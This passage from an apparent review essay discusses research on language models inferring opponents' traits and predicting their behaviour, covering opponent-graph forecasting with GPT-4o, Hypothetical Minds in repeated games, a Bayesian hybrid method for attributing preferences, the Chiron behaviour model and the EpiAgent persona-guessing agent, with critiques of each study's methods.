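The fixed graph contains nothing learned about the particular opponent, yet it accounts for 12.6 points of the 17.7-point fall in error. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore came from organising the forecast, which suggests that GPT-4o had been making poor use of information it already had.

The learned steps reduced the error by only 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 32 points. Only the closest number wins, so slightly better forecasts might decide many rounds, or the learned steps might have helped GPT-4o choose its own number in some other way. The fixed graph in effect removes the first stage, learning about the opponent. No version removes the second stage by giving GPT-4o the learned graph and letting it predict freely, so the comparison can't show how much each stage depends on the other.

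The experiment also does not measure attribution. Nobody knows the true causal graph of an opponent played by GPT-4o, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are not verified accounts of how it decides. The method saves every step of reasoning that ends in a correct forecast, so it can save bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether weaker models could use a description they had not built. They gave two such models the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built for one opponent, then had them face that same opponent. Llama-3-8B's error fell from 76.1% to 45.8%, and its win rate rose from 7% to 31%. GPT-4o's error with its own graph was 25.3%, so Llama-3-8B evidently had trouble both building a description and using one. Because the opponent stayed the same, the test measured transfer only to a new predictor. The method did well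 against several kinds of opponent, but only after five practice games, and no people took part.

### From a forecast to a better move

A better forecast still has to lead to a better choice. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, studied this step using Hypothetical Minds, the hypothesis-testing agent that struggled with simple programs in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*. The agent gives each of its theories about the opponent's strategy a value *V*, which changes after every forecast:

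new V = old V + 0.3 × (r − old V),

where r is 1 for a correct forecast and −1 for a wrong one. The agent trusts a theory once its value reaches 0.7, which takes four correct forecasts in a row from a starting value of 0.

Liu, Zhang and Wen found that the agent could forecast its opponent and still play badly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, it kept defecting and ended up earning 2 points a round for mutual defection instead of 6 for mutual cooperation. They added one step for the agent to review its past choices and another for it to revise its strategy. The new version restored cooperation with tit-for-tat. In rock-paper-scissors, it earned the highest payoffs overall, although the original did about as well against opponents that always made the same move.

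The paper's explanation of how the agent escaped mutual defection is incomplete. The review measures regret, the points lost by not making the best reply to what the opponent did. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best reply, so by this measure the agent should regret cooperating and never regret defecting. Something else in the added steps must have led it to cooperate. GPT-4o without any of these additions did about as well in this game overall and better against some opponents. The agent improved at choosing moves, which doesn't show that it got better at either attribution or prediction. There were also no human players for comparison.

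### Leaving the inversion to a calculation

In the hybrid method of Gelpí and colleagues, a language model makes estimates and an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule to them. This method can test whether models infer traits badly because they lack a forward model, which predicts actions from traits, or because they fail to invert it.

In their restaurant example, GPT-4o had a list of 20 possible preferences. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the diner's moves best fitted the preference order Japanese, Chinese, Mexican. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave this order a probability of 1.2%. Chain-of-thought raised that to 11.9%, and the hybrid method raised it to 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open, the hybrid method gave the same order only 0.3%, so the method had not simply learned to favour Japanese food.

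In a second study, with ten different journeys and seven language models, Gelpí and colleagues had the models apply Bayes' rule themselves, using the likelihoods they had already estimated. GPT-4o did about as well as the program, while some smaller models, such as Mixtral and Gemma 2, did significantly worse. GPT-4o could therefore predict what a diner with given tastes would do, and could do the arithmetic to work backwards from those predictions once it had written them out, but it wasn't reliable when asked for the answer directly.

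Here, predicting actions from traits worked well and inferring traits from behaviour was the weak step, the opposite of Yin and colleagues' account of the wargame. Predicting actions was also much easier, because a hungry person usually walks towards the food they like.

Gelpí and colleagues tested the method only on attribution, which it improved. It needs no practice with a particular person, so it can be applied to a new one straight away. Their only comparison with human participants used 300 questions about what someone is looking for in an apartment. Humans answered 74.0% correctly, GPT-4 alone 34.0%, and GPT-4 with the hybrid method 67.5%. More than half of the gain came from one of the four types of question, in which the person's beliefs change during the search. GPT-4 alone got 2.7% of these right, compared with 80.4% for the hybrid method and 65.0% for humans. The method helped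 much less on questions about people with false beliefs, raising accuracy from 42.7% to 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for humans.

### Training on both directions

If attribution and prediction rely on the same forward model, training on one might help the other. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Chiron, on both. Chiron takes a person's questionnaire answers, essays or posts as input, scores the person on up to 109 psychological characteristics, and predicts their answers to new questions. The scores are computed directly from the model's internal activity, much as with a probe, and training on either task updates the same underlying model.

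Chiron's scores correlated at 0.39 with people's descriptions of themselves, compared with at most 0.35 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chiron predicted individual answers with an accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for the other three models. It also predicted more accurately than they did for new people and for kinds of questionnaire left out of the prediction training.

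Chiron is therefore better than current leading models at both inferring traits and predicting behaviour, but this doesn't show that either ability helped the other. Chiron learned from more than a million recorded answers, which could have improved its predictions without the trait scores. Showing a mutual benefit would require comparing Chiron with versions trained on each task alone. Most of the behaviour it predicted consists of questionnaire answers, which are much closer to self-description than moves in a game are. The comparisons were with other models, so they don't show how well a human judge would do with the same records.

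*EpiAgent* (2026) uses prediction to train inference in games. Each player has a hidden persona that encourages a particular style of bargaining or betting. The agent guesses its opponent's persona, then chooses its own move. It is not told whether the guess was right. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the opponent's next response, calculated as if the guess were correct.

In the attack game, if the opponent attacks after the agent guesses "risk-seeker", the guess would score log 0.7, or −0.36. A guess of "risk-averse" would score log 0.3, or −1.20. Against a real risk-seeker, who sometimes holds, the right guess would average −0.61 per round and the wrong one −0.95. An agent can therefore learn to identify traits from opponents' next actions alone.

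The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, by having it play against itself in a bargaining game and a simple form of poker. Training alternated between guessing personas and choosing moves. A version that also guessed personas but was trained only on choosing moves scored lower, with 0.20 points per game instead of 0.32 in bargaining and 0.03 instead of 0.09 in poker. The model trained on both also became more accurate at guessing personas, although it never saw the correct answers.

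To check whether the agent used its guesses, the researchers replaced them with random personas or the true one. The table gives the average reward per game.

| Game and role | Random persona | Agent's own guess | True persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first role | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Bargaining, second role | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, first role | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Poker, second role | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

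In three of the four roles, the agent gained 72% to 80% as much from its own guesses as it could from knowing the true persona. In the fourth, it gained 23% as much. After this training, even a small model can infer something like a trait and use it in its own choices. It is less clear whether the model also predicts opponents better, because the training uses predictions to score the guesses but does not train the predictions directly.

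The gains carried over to opponents that used other reasoning methods, but all of these opponents used the same language model and the same set of personas. The agent predicts an opponent's response from what it would do itself with the same persona. This is close to what Premack and Woodruff called empathy, and it works well when the opponent is a copy of the same model. The experiments did not include human opponents, who may express the same disposition in quite different moves.
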